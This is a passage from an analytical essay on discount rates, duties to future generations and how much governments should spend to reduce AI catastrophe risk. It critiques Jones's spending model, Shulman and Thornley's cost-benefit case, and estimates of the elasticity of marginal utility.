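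In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even when one takes into account theories that are indifferent to it. He thinks person-affecting views often give implausible results, especially about lives full of suffering. Nearly everyone thinks adding a miserable life would be bad, but this is hard to explain if adding a happy one is neutral. Defenders of these views can treat the two cases differently, but they then need a reason to.

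Someone unsure whether future lives count might weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be right. A person who thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that future lives count would still put the loss in the example at 85 years of present consumption or more. Philosophers disagree about whether moral theories can be averaged this way, and someone convinced of the person-affecting view would have no reason to do it.

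Other theories count future people but don't add up their wellbeing. If the aim is the highest average wellbeing, future lives matter only as far as they raise that average. With η at 2, a year of life has a wellbeing of nearly 7 for rich descendants and 6 for the average American today. Measured against such Americans, each descendant's year adds less than 1, rather than the nearly 7 it would add to a total. The only loss from extinction is then the small gain in wellbeing that wealth would have brought.

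A person-affecting view counts the deaths of everyone alive when the disaster happens. If it happens in the next decade or two, most of the dead would be people alive now.

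## The reply that people alive today are the ones at risk

If an AI catastrophe happened within the next few years, spending on safety would protect the people paying for it. The case for that spending would then not depend on how rich their descendants become or on whether people not yet born matter morally.

Discounting also matters much less over such a short time. After five years of 10% growth, people are about 1.6 times richer than today, compared with 148 times after fifty. At a discount rate of 16%, a dollar of benefit keeps 45% of its value over five years, 20% over ten and 0.03% over fifty. Even an official who mistakenly discounted today's price of a life at this rate would undervalue preventing a death five years away by only about half.

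### When the danger might come

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds largely because of one estimate by METR, a research organisation, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

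Estimates of the danger vary much more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also in September, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

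Broader panels give lower figures. The table shows two sets of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Experts answered in May and June 2026, and four leading AI models answered a similar question in September.

| Catastrophe by | Expert panel | Median of four AI models |
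|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The experts place three of their five percentage points of risk this century after 2050, when many of today's taxpayers will be dead, so self-interest covers less than half of the danger. Each person's risk of dying could also be much lower than the table suggests, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive.

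### What Jones calculates

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what purely selfish people would pay to reduce the risk. He starts with a rough calculation based on the value American agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. If the danger would come sometime in the next twenty years, people could spend around 5% of GDP a year on removing it, provided the spending works.

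His model adds the question of how well it works. Each person spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If V is the wellbeing in the rest of a person's life and β is the reduction for its lateness, the best amount satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the wellbeing a person loses by giving up one more dollar. The right side is the fall in risk from spending that dollar, multiplied by the wellbeing at stake. People should keep spending to reduce the risk until the two sides are equal.

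In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the danger comes in ten years, and no amount of money could remove more than half the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the total from 1% to 0.75%. Jones sets η at 2 and ρ at 1%, and gives future generations no weight. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%.

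Since nobody knows these inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the risk from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the date of the danger. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so very few runs fall in between.

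According to Jones, the best amount is zero when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of that risk, measured in years of income. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk were a tenth as large, or if spending were a fifth as effective, the product would fall below 1 and people should spend nothing.

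### The baseline costs more than it saves

The 15.8% figure cannot be right. Giving up 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. Removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only about 1.2 years of income by Jones's valuation, and this spending removes just a third of that risk. The other cases have the same problem.

| Case | Best share of GDP per year, according to Jones | Total cost, in years of income | Value of the risk removed, in years of income |
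|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The cause appears to be a mix-up of units. The model treats the ten years before the danger as a single period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. It therefore counts ten years of risk reduction from the spending but only one year of sacrifice. Jones repeats the figures in slides from August 2025, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still reports an average of about 8%.

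Once the full cost is counted, the condition no longer depends on T, and the best amount to spend is zero when ξ × WTP is below 1. That product is 0.3 in the baseline, so people should spend nothing. In the exact solution of the corrected model, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. By a rough calculation, the best amount would be zero in more than four in five of the simulated runs.

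The correction makes the answer depend heavily on whose estimate of the risk one believes. Jones's enormous figures are about right if the risk is 10%, as Hubinger estimates, but far too high if the expert panel is correct. Someone unsure whom to believe should average the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be correct, because the benefit of safety spending is proportional to the risk. For example, if there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 10% and it is otherwise zero, the average is 2.5%, which is just enough to justify some spending.

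Many AI researchers would put the risk above that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, warns that question wording can bias such surveys, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complains that many of them take a doomer's perspective.

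The corrected baseline gives zero because it assumes that spending the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $310 billion, lowers the risk by only 0.0035 percentage points. That figure is a guess, and the model also assumes that the first billion dollars reduces the risk hardly more than the hundredth billion does. If a few cheap measures would achieve much of the reduction, a small budget could be well worth spending even when a huge one is not.

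### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the American government should already be paying for such measures under its usual rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% over the next decade. This gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

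They propose a package of vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they think, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average that would save at least 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

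The 7% discount rate would be too low if growth exploded. At 16%, the benefit shrinks to about $256 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test, but only if the price of a life stays at today's level. If that price rises with wealth, only ρ remains in the discount rate, and the benefit is about $1.15 trillion.

The estimate of 0.1 points is harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that seem just like ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points more likely. But the 0.1-point estimate is still a judgement unsupported by measurement. It implies that each dollar lowers the risk more than twenty times as much as in Jones's baseline, although it also counts catastrophes that would not kill everyone.

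Most of the package's cost is for biosecurity, and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion would have to eliminate roughly 1/700 of that risk.

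### Putting a price on a shared risk

Both calculations take the price people put on small, private risks, mainly those of slightly more dangerous jobs, and apply it to a large risk that everyone shares. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance, because each further dollar is harder to give up as their budget shrinks.

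Simple multiplication slightly overstates the most a person would give up to remove a 1% risk. With Jones's values, it gives 12% of income for ten years, when the true maximum is 11%. For a 10% risk, it gives 122% of income, which nobody could pay, and the true maximum is 55%.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in AI safety, but she doubts that governments will spend as much as Jones's value per life implies. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of losing its population to an asteroid by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This implies a value of around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a person ten years from now.

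This low figure probably doesn't reflect what people think a life is worth. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. For a selfish person, dying along with everyone else is at least as bad as dying alone. Governments may spend little because voters cannot judge tiny probabilities, or because each country hopes that others will pay. The figure is therefore better evidence of what governments are likely to do than of what they should do. Free-riding may be worse with AI, since a country that holds back also gives up profits.

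Jones also points to Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of people. If a 1% risk from AI justifies a proportional sacrifice, people should give up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. The annual figure fits Jones's claim that spending at least 1% is usually worthwhile, but it is far below 15.8%.

The comparison is weak even at the lower figure. Jones grants that few people think the 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so the 4% wasn't the price of removing a 0.3% risk, and nobody knows exactly how many deaths the precautions prevented. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that makes AI safer protects everyone. Lashkari points out that the pandemic's deaths and costs were plain to see, while for AI the nature of both is still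 unclear.

### Current spending and what more would buy

Estimates of current spending depend on what counts as safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a machine-compiled wiki page, puts worldwide spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is less than $100 million, but it covers only spending to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

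In January 2026 Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is at least 250 times the wiki's estimate and more than all that private investment. His slides end with $100 billion, which he calls straightforward to justify.

Suppose the United States added $10 billion a year, roughly ten times what the world spends now, to these budgets for ten years. If we count only American lives and value them at Jones's price, the spending would pay for itself by lowering each person's risk of death by about 0.004 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that is 1/230 of it.

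The spending is harder to justify on the expert panel's figures. If the panel's risk rises steadily between 2030 and 2050, the chance of a catastrophe by 2036 is about 0.8%. If the catastrophe then killed only a tenth of humanity, each person's risk would be 0.08%, and the extra $10 billion a year would have to remove about a twentieth of that, which seems achievable. Spending $310 billion a year would have to lower the risk by 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the entire 0.08%. If the risk were 1%, that spending would have to remove about an eighth of it. A tenfold increase is therefore much easier to defend than Jones's 1% of GDP.

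It is uncertain whether money can buy even this much safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves computing power from customers to safety research during an 18-month takeoff. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a more dangerous scenario. Gan says these results follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of real ones. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online forum discussion of Jones's paper, a commenter points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse. If some of them are right, more money could do harm.

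The most effective measure may be to slow AI development rather than fund safety research. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that dramatically slowing AI progress is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari makes the related point that Jones's model separates safety spending from the pace of AI development, even though most actual proposals affect both. A slowdown costs far more than a research budget, and it could also lead to deaths, since faster progress might cure diseases that kill people now, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues.

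### What present people would not pay for

Shulman and Thornley do not claim that cost-benefit analysis supports everything longtermists might want. Longtermists care especially about humanity's distant future, and many think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on this belief would make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects. Shulman and Thornley think the public would vote such a government out, and that longtermists should not ask for these policies even in private.

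Cost-benefit analysis also gives little support to refuges, shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because they would save hardly anyone alive today, though they might save everyone who comes later. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year.

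They believe this policy would lower existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and further measures add little. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. Either of two measures would halve the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

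This reply is plausible for pandemics but less so for AI. If a long slowdown would make AI much safer, but people alive today would lose too much by waiting, the slowdown would fail a cost-benefit analysis even though it is the measure that matters most. People today also have almost no selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe fifty years away.

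## The reply that wealth does not cancel duties to descendants

People may still have a duty to prevent a distant disaster even when self-interest does not require it. The Cato Institute's *How Should We Value Future* grants that steeply discounting later harms is hard to defend, but finds it unclear how much wellbeing people should give up for descendants who will probably be much wealthier. Several philosophers accept that extra money benefits the rich less, but deny that this settles what people owe their descendants.

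In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, a factory has buried a tank of chemical waste that will leak in 46 years. If growth is 10% a year, compounded continuously as in the earlier tables, the people living above the tank then will be 100 times richer than the townspeople are now. The leak will take a year of healthy life from each of eight residents and ruin property worth $50 million. Digging the tank up now would cost $10 million, or $1,000 per person.

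With η at 1.5 and ρ at zero, each dollar the residents lose counts a thousandth as much as a dollar today, so the ruined property counts as $50,000. The injuries count as much as they would today, because the price of health rises with wealth. At Jones's price for a year of life, the injuries come to about $2.6 million. The total is about a quarter of the cost of removal, so on this calculation the town should leave the tank where it is.

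### Injuring the rich and refusing them a gift

In *Intergenerational Justice*, Marc Davidson (2012) argues that calculations like this treat injuring people as if it were declining to give them a gift. He compares future victims to victims living across a border, using the example of a Mexican factory that pollutes the air of Americans, who are about five times richer than Mexicans. A dollar of damage therefore matters less to the Americans than a dollar spent on prevention matters to the Mexicans. No court would accept this as a reason to let the pollution continue, and Davidson finds it unthinkable that the Mexican government would publish such an analysis.

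Davidson starts from the premise that like cases deserve like treatment. When women lacked the social security that men had, justice required letting them into the existing scheme, and it would have been out of place to debate whether their benefits should follow utilitarian principles. Davidson thinks future people likewise have a claim to the protection that living people already enjoy. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets people spend their money on themselves but requires them to take reasonable care not to injure others. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The formula does not discount the harm when the victim is rich. The leak is certain and the property damage alone is five times the cost of removal, so the town would be negligent.

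Davidson would therefore use two discount rates. Harm to people's bodies or property gets a rate of zero, however rich the victims are. People can discount benefits that nobody has a right to as steeply as they like. The Mexican factory, for example, could entirely ignore American jobs lost to its competition. Ordinary investment stays optional, so Davidson avoids Arrow's conclusion that people might have to save most of their income.

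Whether the present generation violates its descendants' rights depends on what it owns. Great-grandparents who squander the family fortune may behave badly, but they don't violate anyone's rights. Davidson accepts this for people's own possessions, so the townspeople could let their factory fall into ruin. The leak is different because it would destroy things that later residents had built themselves.

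Who made the hazard also matters. If the poison were a natural deposit, digging it up would be a rescue, and most people think a smaller burden can excuse someone from a duty to rescue than from a duty not to injure. By the same reasoning, an AI company's duty to make its own systems safe is stricter than taxpayers' duty to fund asteroid defence.

Parfit raised a deeper problem, which is that the victims may have no grounds for complaint. A large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people it injures might never have existed without it. Davidson thinks nobody has solved this problem, and that governments should keep treating future people as possible victims until someone does. The problem is smaller for hazards due in the next decade or two, since many of the victims are already alive.

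Davidson's zero rate has an odd result when the wealth gap is large. Suppose property damage grows in proportion to wealth. If the tank leaked today, under people as poor as the townspeople, it would ruin only about $500,000 worth of property. The total harm would be about $2.5 million, and the town could reasonably leave the tank alone. So the town would owe rich strangers a precaution that it doesn't owe its own members. Liability law has a similar result, since a driver who dents an expensive car owes the full repair. But for health the result becomes absurd. The future residents would price a year of life at about $325 million, so eight years at a zero rate come to $2.6 billion, or $260,000 for every person in the town. A zero rate gives present and future injuries roughly equal weight only if the analyst uses today's price for a year of life.

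For climate damage, Davidson avoids the problem by assuming that richer societies are also less vulnerable, so that a given amount of warming does about as much damage later as it would now. He admits this is uncertain. If the same assumption held for the tank, the property damage would fall to $500,000 and his rule would also allow the town to leave the tank in the ground.

### Reasonable care and the present poor

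Every policy puts somebody in the future at some risk, so a right never to be endangered would forbid roads, medicines and most of industry. Davidson answers that the law requires only reasonable care, and lets people weigh a risk against the cost of preventing it. This is sensible, but it again raises the question of how to compare a poor person's dollar with a rich person's. Courts count them equally. Some legal scholars have argued that total wellbeing would be higher if the standard of care depended on both sides' wealth, but Davidson replies that a government shouldn't apply a rule to future people before adopting it for its own citizens.

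His reply works better when the people harmed live across a border than when they belong to a later generation. Among living people, a government can make the poor pay in full for damage to the rich and then redistribute money through taxes. But Beard and Kaczmarek observe that nobody can tax future people to benefit present ones. Public debt can partly substitute for such a tax if the town borrows to remove the tank and later residents repay the loan.

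An activity that creates a hazard may also make the victims rich. American tort law weighs a risk against the usefulness of the act, so the factory's contribution to growth counts in favour of running it. But the town can dig up the tank without giving up that growth, so the growth does not justify leaving the tank in the ground.

Costs to the present poor are a more serious objection. Davidson says we may sympathise with Robin Hood if people are starving, but denies that countries like the United States or the Netherlands are too poor to take reasonable care. The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that the human rights threatened by climate change do not become less important over time, but in a passage Lloyd quotes, he allows that it may be right to favour needier people. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* makes the right itself depend partly on how well off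 people are overall and how badly off the worst off are. On a view like this, the rich residents would still have a claim against the town, but a weaker one if the town had to close its only clinic to pay for the work.

Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, argues that people need not sacrifice themselves for others who would be much better off anyway, however many there are. Nordhaus had objected that Stern's low discount rate would, by his calculation, justify cutting consumption per person from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year now. The sacrifice would prevent descendants living on $130,000 a year from losing $130 a year, starting in two centuries and continuing forever. Rendall replies that a higher rate blocks this conclusion only if there are few enough descendants. At 4%, the sacrifice would be worthwhile even to prevent a single year's loss if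 the future population were more than 108,000 times today's. Anyone who would still refuse believes in a limit on what a generation owes, and a discount rate doesn't capture that limit.

Parfit makes the same point in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. Suppose a generation could, by making the same sacrifice, prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later. A limit on how much it must sacrifice gives it no reason to prevent the minor one instead, but a discount rate might.

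Rendall's permission to refuse is harder to extend to hazards that people create themselves. Someone who may keep $1,000 rather than give it to a millionaire still may not save $1,000 by dumping waste in the millionaire's well. The permission is therefore easier to defend for the natural deposit than for the tank.

### Weights for wealth instead of a rate for time

Parfit and Cowen accept that an extra dollar may do less for the rich, and Parfit also finds the prioritarian view plausible. But they object to discounting for time on these grounds, because these are reasons to give less weight to gains for rich people, whenever they live. Parfit writes, "We should say what we mean". Cowen would give each gain or loss an explicit weight based on the wealth of the person affected, with no separate rate for time.

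If everyone above the tank is exactly 100 times richer than the townspeople, their dollars get a weight of 1/1,000 under both this method and the Ramsey rule. The two methods differ when some later people are not rich.

Legal Planet's *Discount Rates and Middle-Class Stagnation* (2013) describes a case in which the gains from growth go to an elite half of the population. Suppose half the residents are 199 times as rich as the townspeople and the other half are no richer at all. Average wealth is still 100 times the townspeople's, so a discount rate based on average growth still values each dollar of damage at a thousandth of a dollar. If each half's losses are weighted separately, the poorer half's dollars count in full. If both halves lose the same amount, the property damage then counts as $25 million, 500 times the first estimate, and the town should dig up the tank. If everyone loses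 the same share of their wealth, most of the damage falls on the rich, and the total is only about five times the first estimate.

Rendall extends this reasoning to possible futures. If there is a 1% chance that growth fails and the residents are no richer than the townspeople, a dollar of damage counts about 11 times as much as it would if they were certain to be richer. The effect is strongest when the hazard itself could cause the poverty, as he thinks climate change might.

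The weights must also apply to the people who pay. If the $10 million comes from people living on a quarter of the average income, each dollar counts eight times as much, and the removal costs the equivalent of $80 million. If it comes from people 25 times richer than average, the removal costs the equivalent of only $80,000, and the original $2.65 million estimate of the harm more than justifies it. The interests of the present poor are therefore a strong reason to tax the present rich, but a weak reason to leave the tank in place.

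Giving less weight to a dollar when descendants are richer is no reason to care less about injuries to them. Prioritarianism does provide a reason, because it gives less weight to benefits for people who are better off. But that reason may be weak, since a hundredfold rise in consumption adds only about a sixth to yearly wellbeing when η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 2.

Parfit also denies that people may discount grave harms to those they are less close to. He thinks the US government could not justify moving nuclear tests that would kill several Americans to the Indian Ocean, where they would kill foreigners instead. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, finds Parfit's case against this kind of discounting unconvincing. But Mogensen appeals to weakening ties between generations, which would be a reason to care less about distant descendants even if they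 were poor.

### Rawls on when saving can stop

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked how much each generation must save for the next. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society or which generation they belong to. One result is the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Applied between generations, it would seem to forbid saving, because the earliest generation is the poorest and later ones cannot repay it. Rawls therefore added a just savings principle.

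Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, divides Rawls's just savings principle into two stages. While a society is still building just institutions, it must save, at a low rate when it is poor and a higher one as it gets richer. Once those institutions are secure, the required net saving falls to zero, and each generation only has to preserve the institutions and the wealth they depend on. Rawls gave no figures for either stage, and he thought a just society did not need a high standard of living. In his later work he suggested that the right principle is the one any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow.

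On this principle, the rich residents have no claim to extra money, and the town doesn't have to remove the tank as a form of saving, though a separate duty not to injure people may require removal. But if the leak would bring down the courts or end self-government, the town would have to act even if the residents stayed 100 times richer, because wealth is not a substitute for just institutions. The principle therefore gives weight to the loss of self-government in an AI takeover, a loss the Ramsey rule cannot value.

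Rawls also puts securing just institutions for later generations ahead of raising the living standards of the poor today. Taken literally, this means making future institutions slightly more secure outweighs any amount of help for today's poor. Rendall objects to a similar priority in theories that aim to give everyone enough. If people who have less than enough always come first, medical care that barely helps a few of them could impoverish everyone else.

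For ordinary saving, Rawls's principle mostly supports the case against sacrifice. Under the principle, a country whose just institutions are secure owes its descendants no further growth. A country still building those institutions must save, but Rawls expects richer generations to save more because the burden on them is lighter. If AI is about to make people many times richer, most of that saving could be left to those richer people.

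Other philosophers doubt that Rawls's principle is stable. Steven Wall argues in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* that the reasons for it also support replacing the difference principle with something less egalitarian. According to Picchio, Wall would allow large benefits to the better off to justify some sacrifice by the worse off. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* questions whether just savings would lead to an economy that stops growing. Picchio thinks people who didn't know which generation they belonged to would choose a principle that requires continual growth. If AI produced that growth anyway, that principle would require little extra saving, though it would presumably still forbid leaving behind a hazard that could end growth.

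## How fast extra money loses value as people grow richer

The replies so far assume that an extra dollar does rich descendants very little good. How little depends on the wealth term in the Ramsey rule, ηg. If η is 1.5, fifty years of 10% growth make a descendant's dollar worth about 1/1,800 of a dollar today. Both inputs are open to doubt, because economists infer η from people whose incomes differ by at most a factor of ten, and g comes from statistics that give odd results when the economy produces new kinds of goods.

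### How economists estimate η

Economists can't observe marginal utility, so they try to infer it from people's choices. Groom and Maddison (2018) look at several kinds of choices in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*.

One way to estimate η, which measures how fast extra money loses value as people grow richer, is to look at how people save. When interest rates rise, savers have a reason to spend less now and more later. If η is high, they respond little because they dislike uneven spending over time. In the standard model, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate makes their spending grow faster by 1/η percentage points. British data from 1970 to 2011 give an η of about 1.6.

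Taxes give another estimate, on the assumption that governments want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of wellbeing. With the standard utility function, this implies

η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

where a is the share of income a person pays in tax and m is the tax rate on the next pound. Someone who pays 20% overall and 30% on the next pound implies an η of 1.6. A flat tax would imply an η of 1.

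How much insurance people buy shows their attitude to risk. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so people who buy plenty of cover must value a pound much more after a loss than before it. Groom and Maddison also use the demand for food and a figure from Richard Layard and colleagues, who compared people's incomes with how satisfied they said they were with their lives.

| Evidence from the UK | Estimate of η | 95% range |
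|---|---|---|
| Income tax, recent rates | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Income tax since 1948 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| Saving | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Insurance | 2.2 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Demand for food | 3.6 | −0.7 to 7.9 |

Pooling all six gives 1.5, with a range of 1.4 to 1.6, which is narrower than the evidence justifies. Pooling gives more weight to precise estimates, so about 85% of the result comes from recent tax rates. Economists know those rates exactly, but not whether Parliament was aiming for equal sacrifice, since governments also care about winning votes and keeping people in work. Without the recent tax rates, the pooled estimate is 1.6 and the range widens to between 1.4 and 1.8.

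Studies of risk-taking elsewhere disagree more. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and found that published figures tend to be too high because some results are more likely to be published than others. After correcting for this, they get an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Hypothetical questions produce even higher numbers. In one survey that Groom and Maddison cite, the median answer about inequality over time implied an η of 8.8. At 2% growth, that would mean a discount rate of more than 17%.

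Experts tend to choose lower values. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 specialists, whose answers for η had a mean of 1.3 and a median of 1. Most did not use the simple Ramsey rule when recommending a discount rate, so their η is only part of their reasoning. Freeman and Groom think the most likely range for the UK is 1 to 1.5 and advise the Treasury to raise its figure from 1 to 1.25. Groom worked on the British estimates, the expert survey and the Treasury review, so these sources are less independent than they look. Hammitt (2026), who studies cost-benefit analysis, thinks every method needs strong, often overlooked assumptions and that the choice is ultimately a matter of judgement.

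This disagreement is tolerable at ordinary growth rates. The table shows how many dollars descendants must receive in fifty years to justify giving up one dollar now, assuming ρ is zero.

| η | 2% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 150 |
| 1.25 | 3.5 | 520 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1,800 |
| 2.2 | 9 | 60,000 |

Even at the lowest value of η, saving must return 10% a year if growth is 10%, so none of these estimates makes ordinary saving for rich descendants easy to justify. The choice of estimate matters more for benefits that grow in proportion to income, because faster growth lowers their value only if η is above 1. The British estimates are mostly above 1, but the corrected average from Elminejad and colleagues is not.

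### A hundredfold is far outside the data

*Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (Equitable Growth, 2025) acknowledges that academics know little about marginal utility at incomes outside the range of about $14,000 to $140,000, which covers roughly 85% of American households. A descendant 148 times richer than today's average American would spend about $6 million a year, far above that range.

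Weighting people's dollars by income can produce extreme weights, which might discredit the method. Equitable Growth therefore recommends limits, including a floor of one-fifth the weight of a typical person's dollar. If the same floor applied to descendants, the break-even yield after fifty years of 10% growth would be $5 instead of $1,800. The floor is an arbitrary convention for comparing people alive today, and $5 would be a poor guess for descendants, but the factor of 360 between the two figures is extrapolation.

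The result is sensitive to the value of η at incomes far above today's. Suppose η is 1.5 until people are ten times richer than today. The break-even yield is then about 470 dollars if η is 1 from that point on, about 120 dollars if it is 0.5, and about 7,000 dollars if it is 2. We can't tell from existing studies which of these values is right.

Trammell points out that 25 years of 30% growth would raise output about a thousandfold, a bigger gap than between a middle-class life today and bare subsistence. He has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the same goods and a greater variety of them. Models of AI-driven growth usually don't include this choice. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for example, has no income effects, which are the changes in what people buy as they get richer.

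### Food and string quartets

Variety matters because of how statisticians measure growth. They average the growth in the quantity of each good, weighting each good by its share of spending. The result is a reliable guide to prosperity if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same proportions at every level of income. In reality, those proportions change with income. The share spent on food, for example, falls from nearly everything for someone who is starving to almost nothing for a billionaire.

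In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. Each good adds to wellbeing separately, up to a ceiling, because a person can get only so much pleasure from apples or violin playing in a day.

To put numbers on this, apply the standard utility function to each good, with η at 2. People pay for a good according to its marginal utility, so once they have plenty of both, their spending on a good is proportional to

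c × c^(−η) = c^(1−η) = 1/c

where c is the quantity of that good. As a good becomes more plentiful, its price falls so fast that people spend less on it in total. Food becomes plentiful faster than music, so spending on quartets rises by 4% a year relative to spending on food.

In the year when people spend half their money on quartets, measured growth is 3%, halfway between the two goods' growth rates of 5% and 1%. After 25 years, quartets make up 73% of spending and growth is 2.1%. After 50 years, they make up 88% and growth is 1.5%. After a century, growth is 1.1%.

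Measured output rises about fivefold over that century, but it would have risen 148-fold if nobody had invented the quartet. People eat exactly the same amount in both worlds, and only those in the slow-growing one have music. If the musicians then all retired, measured output would fall even further below its level in the world without quartets, although people in both worlds would still have the same food.

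This means no single g in the Ramsey rule suits every sacrifice. With ρ at zero, an extra unit of food in this example loses value at 10% a year and an extra quartet at 2%, so after fifty years the food keeps 0.7% of its value and the quartet 37%. A basket of both, in the proportions people buy them, loses value at the average of the two rates, which falls towards 2% as measured growth falls towards 1%. The rule therefore still works in this case if g is measured growth, but not if g is calculated from how much better off descendants will be or from how fast robots could make today's products.

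Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already are. People keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so measured growth never speeds up. He says this could happen in practice because researchers who work on more goods improve each one more slowly, and because producers of a new good start small and need time to learn.

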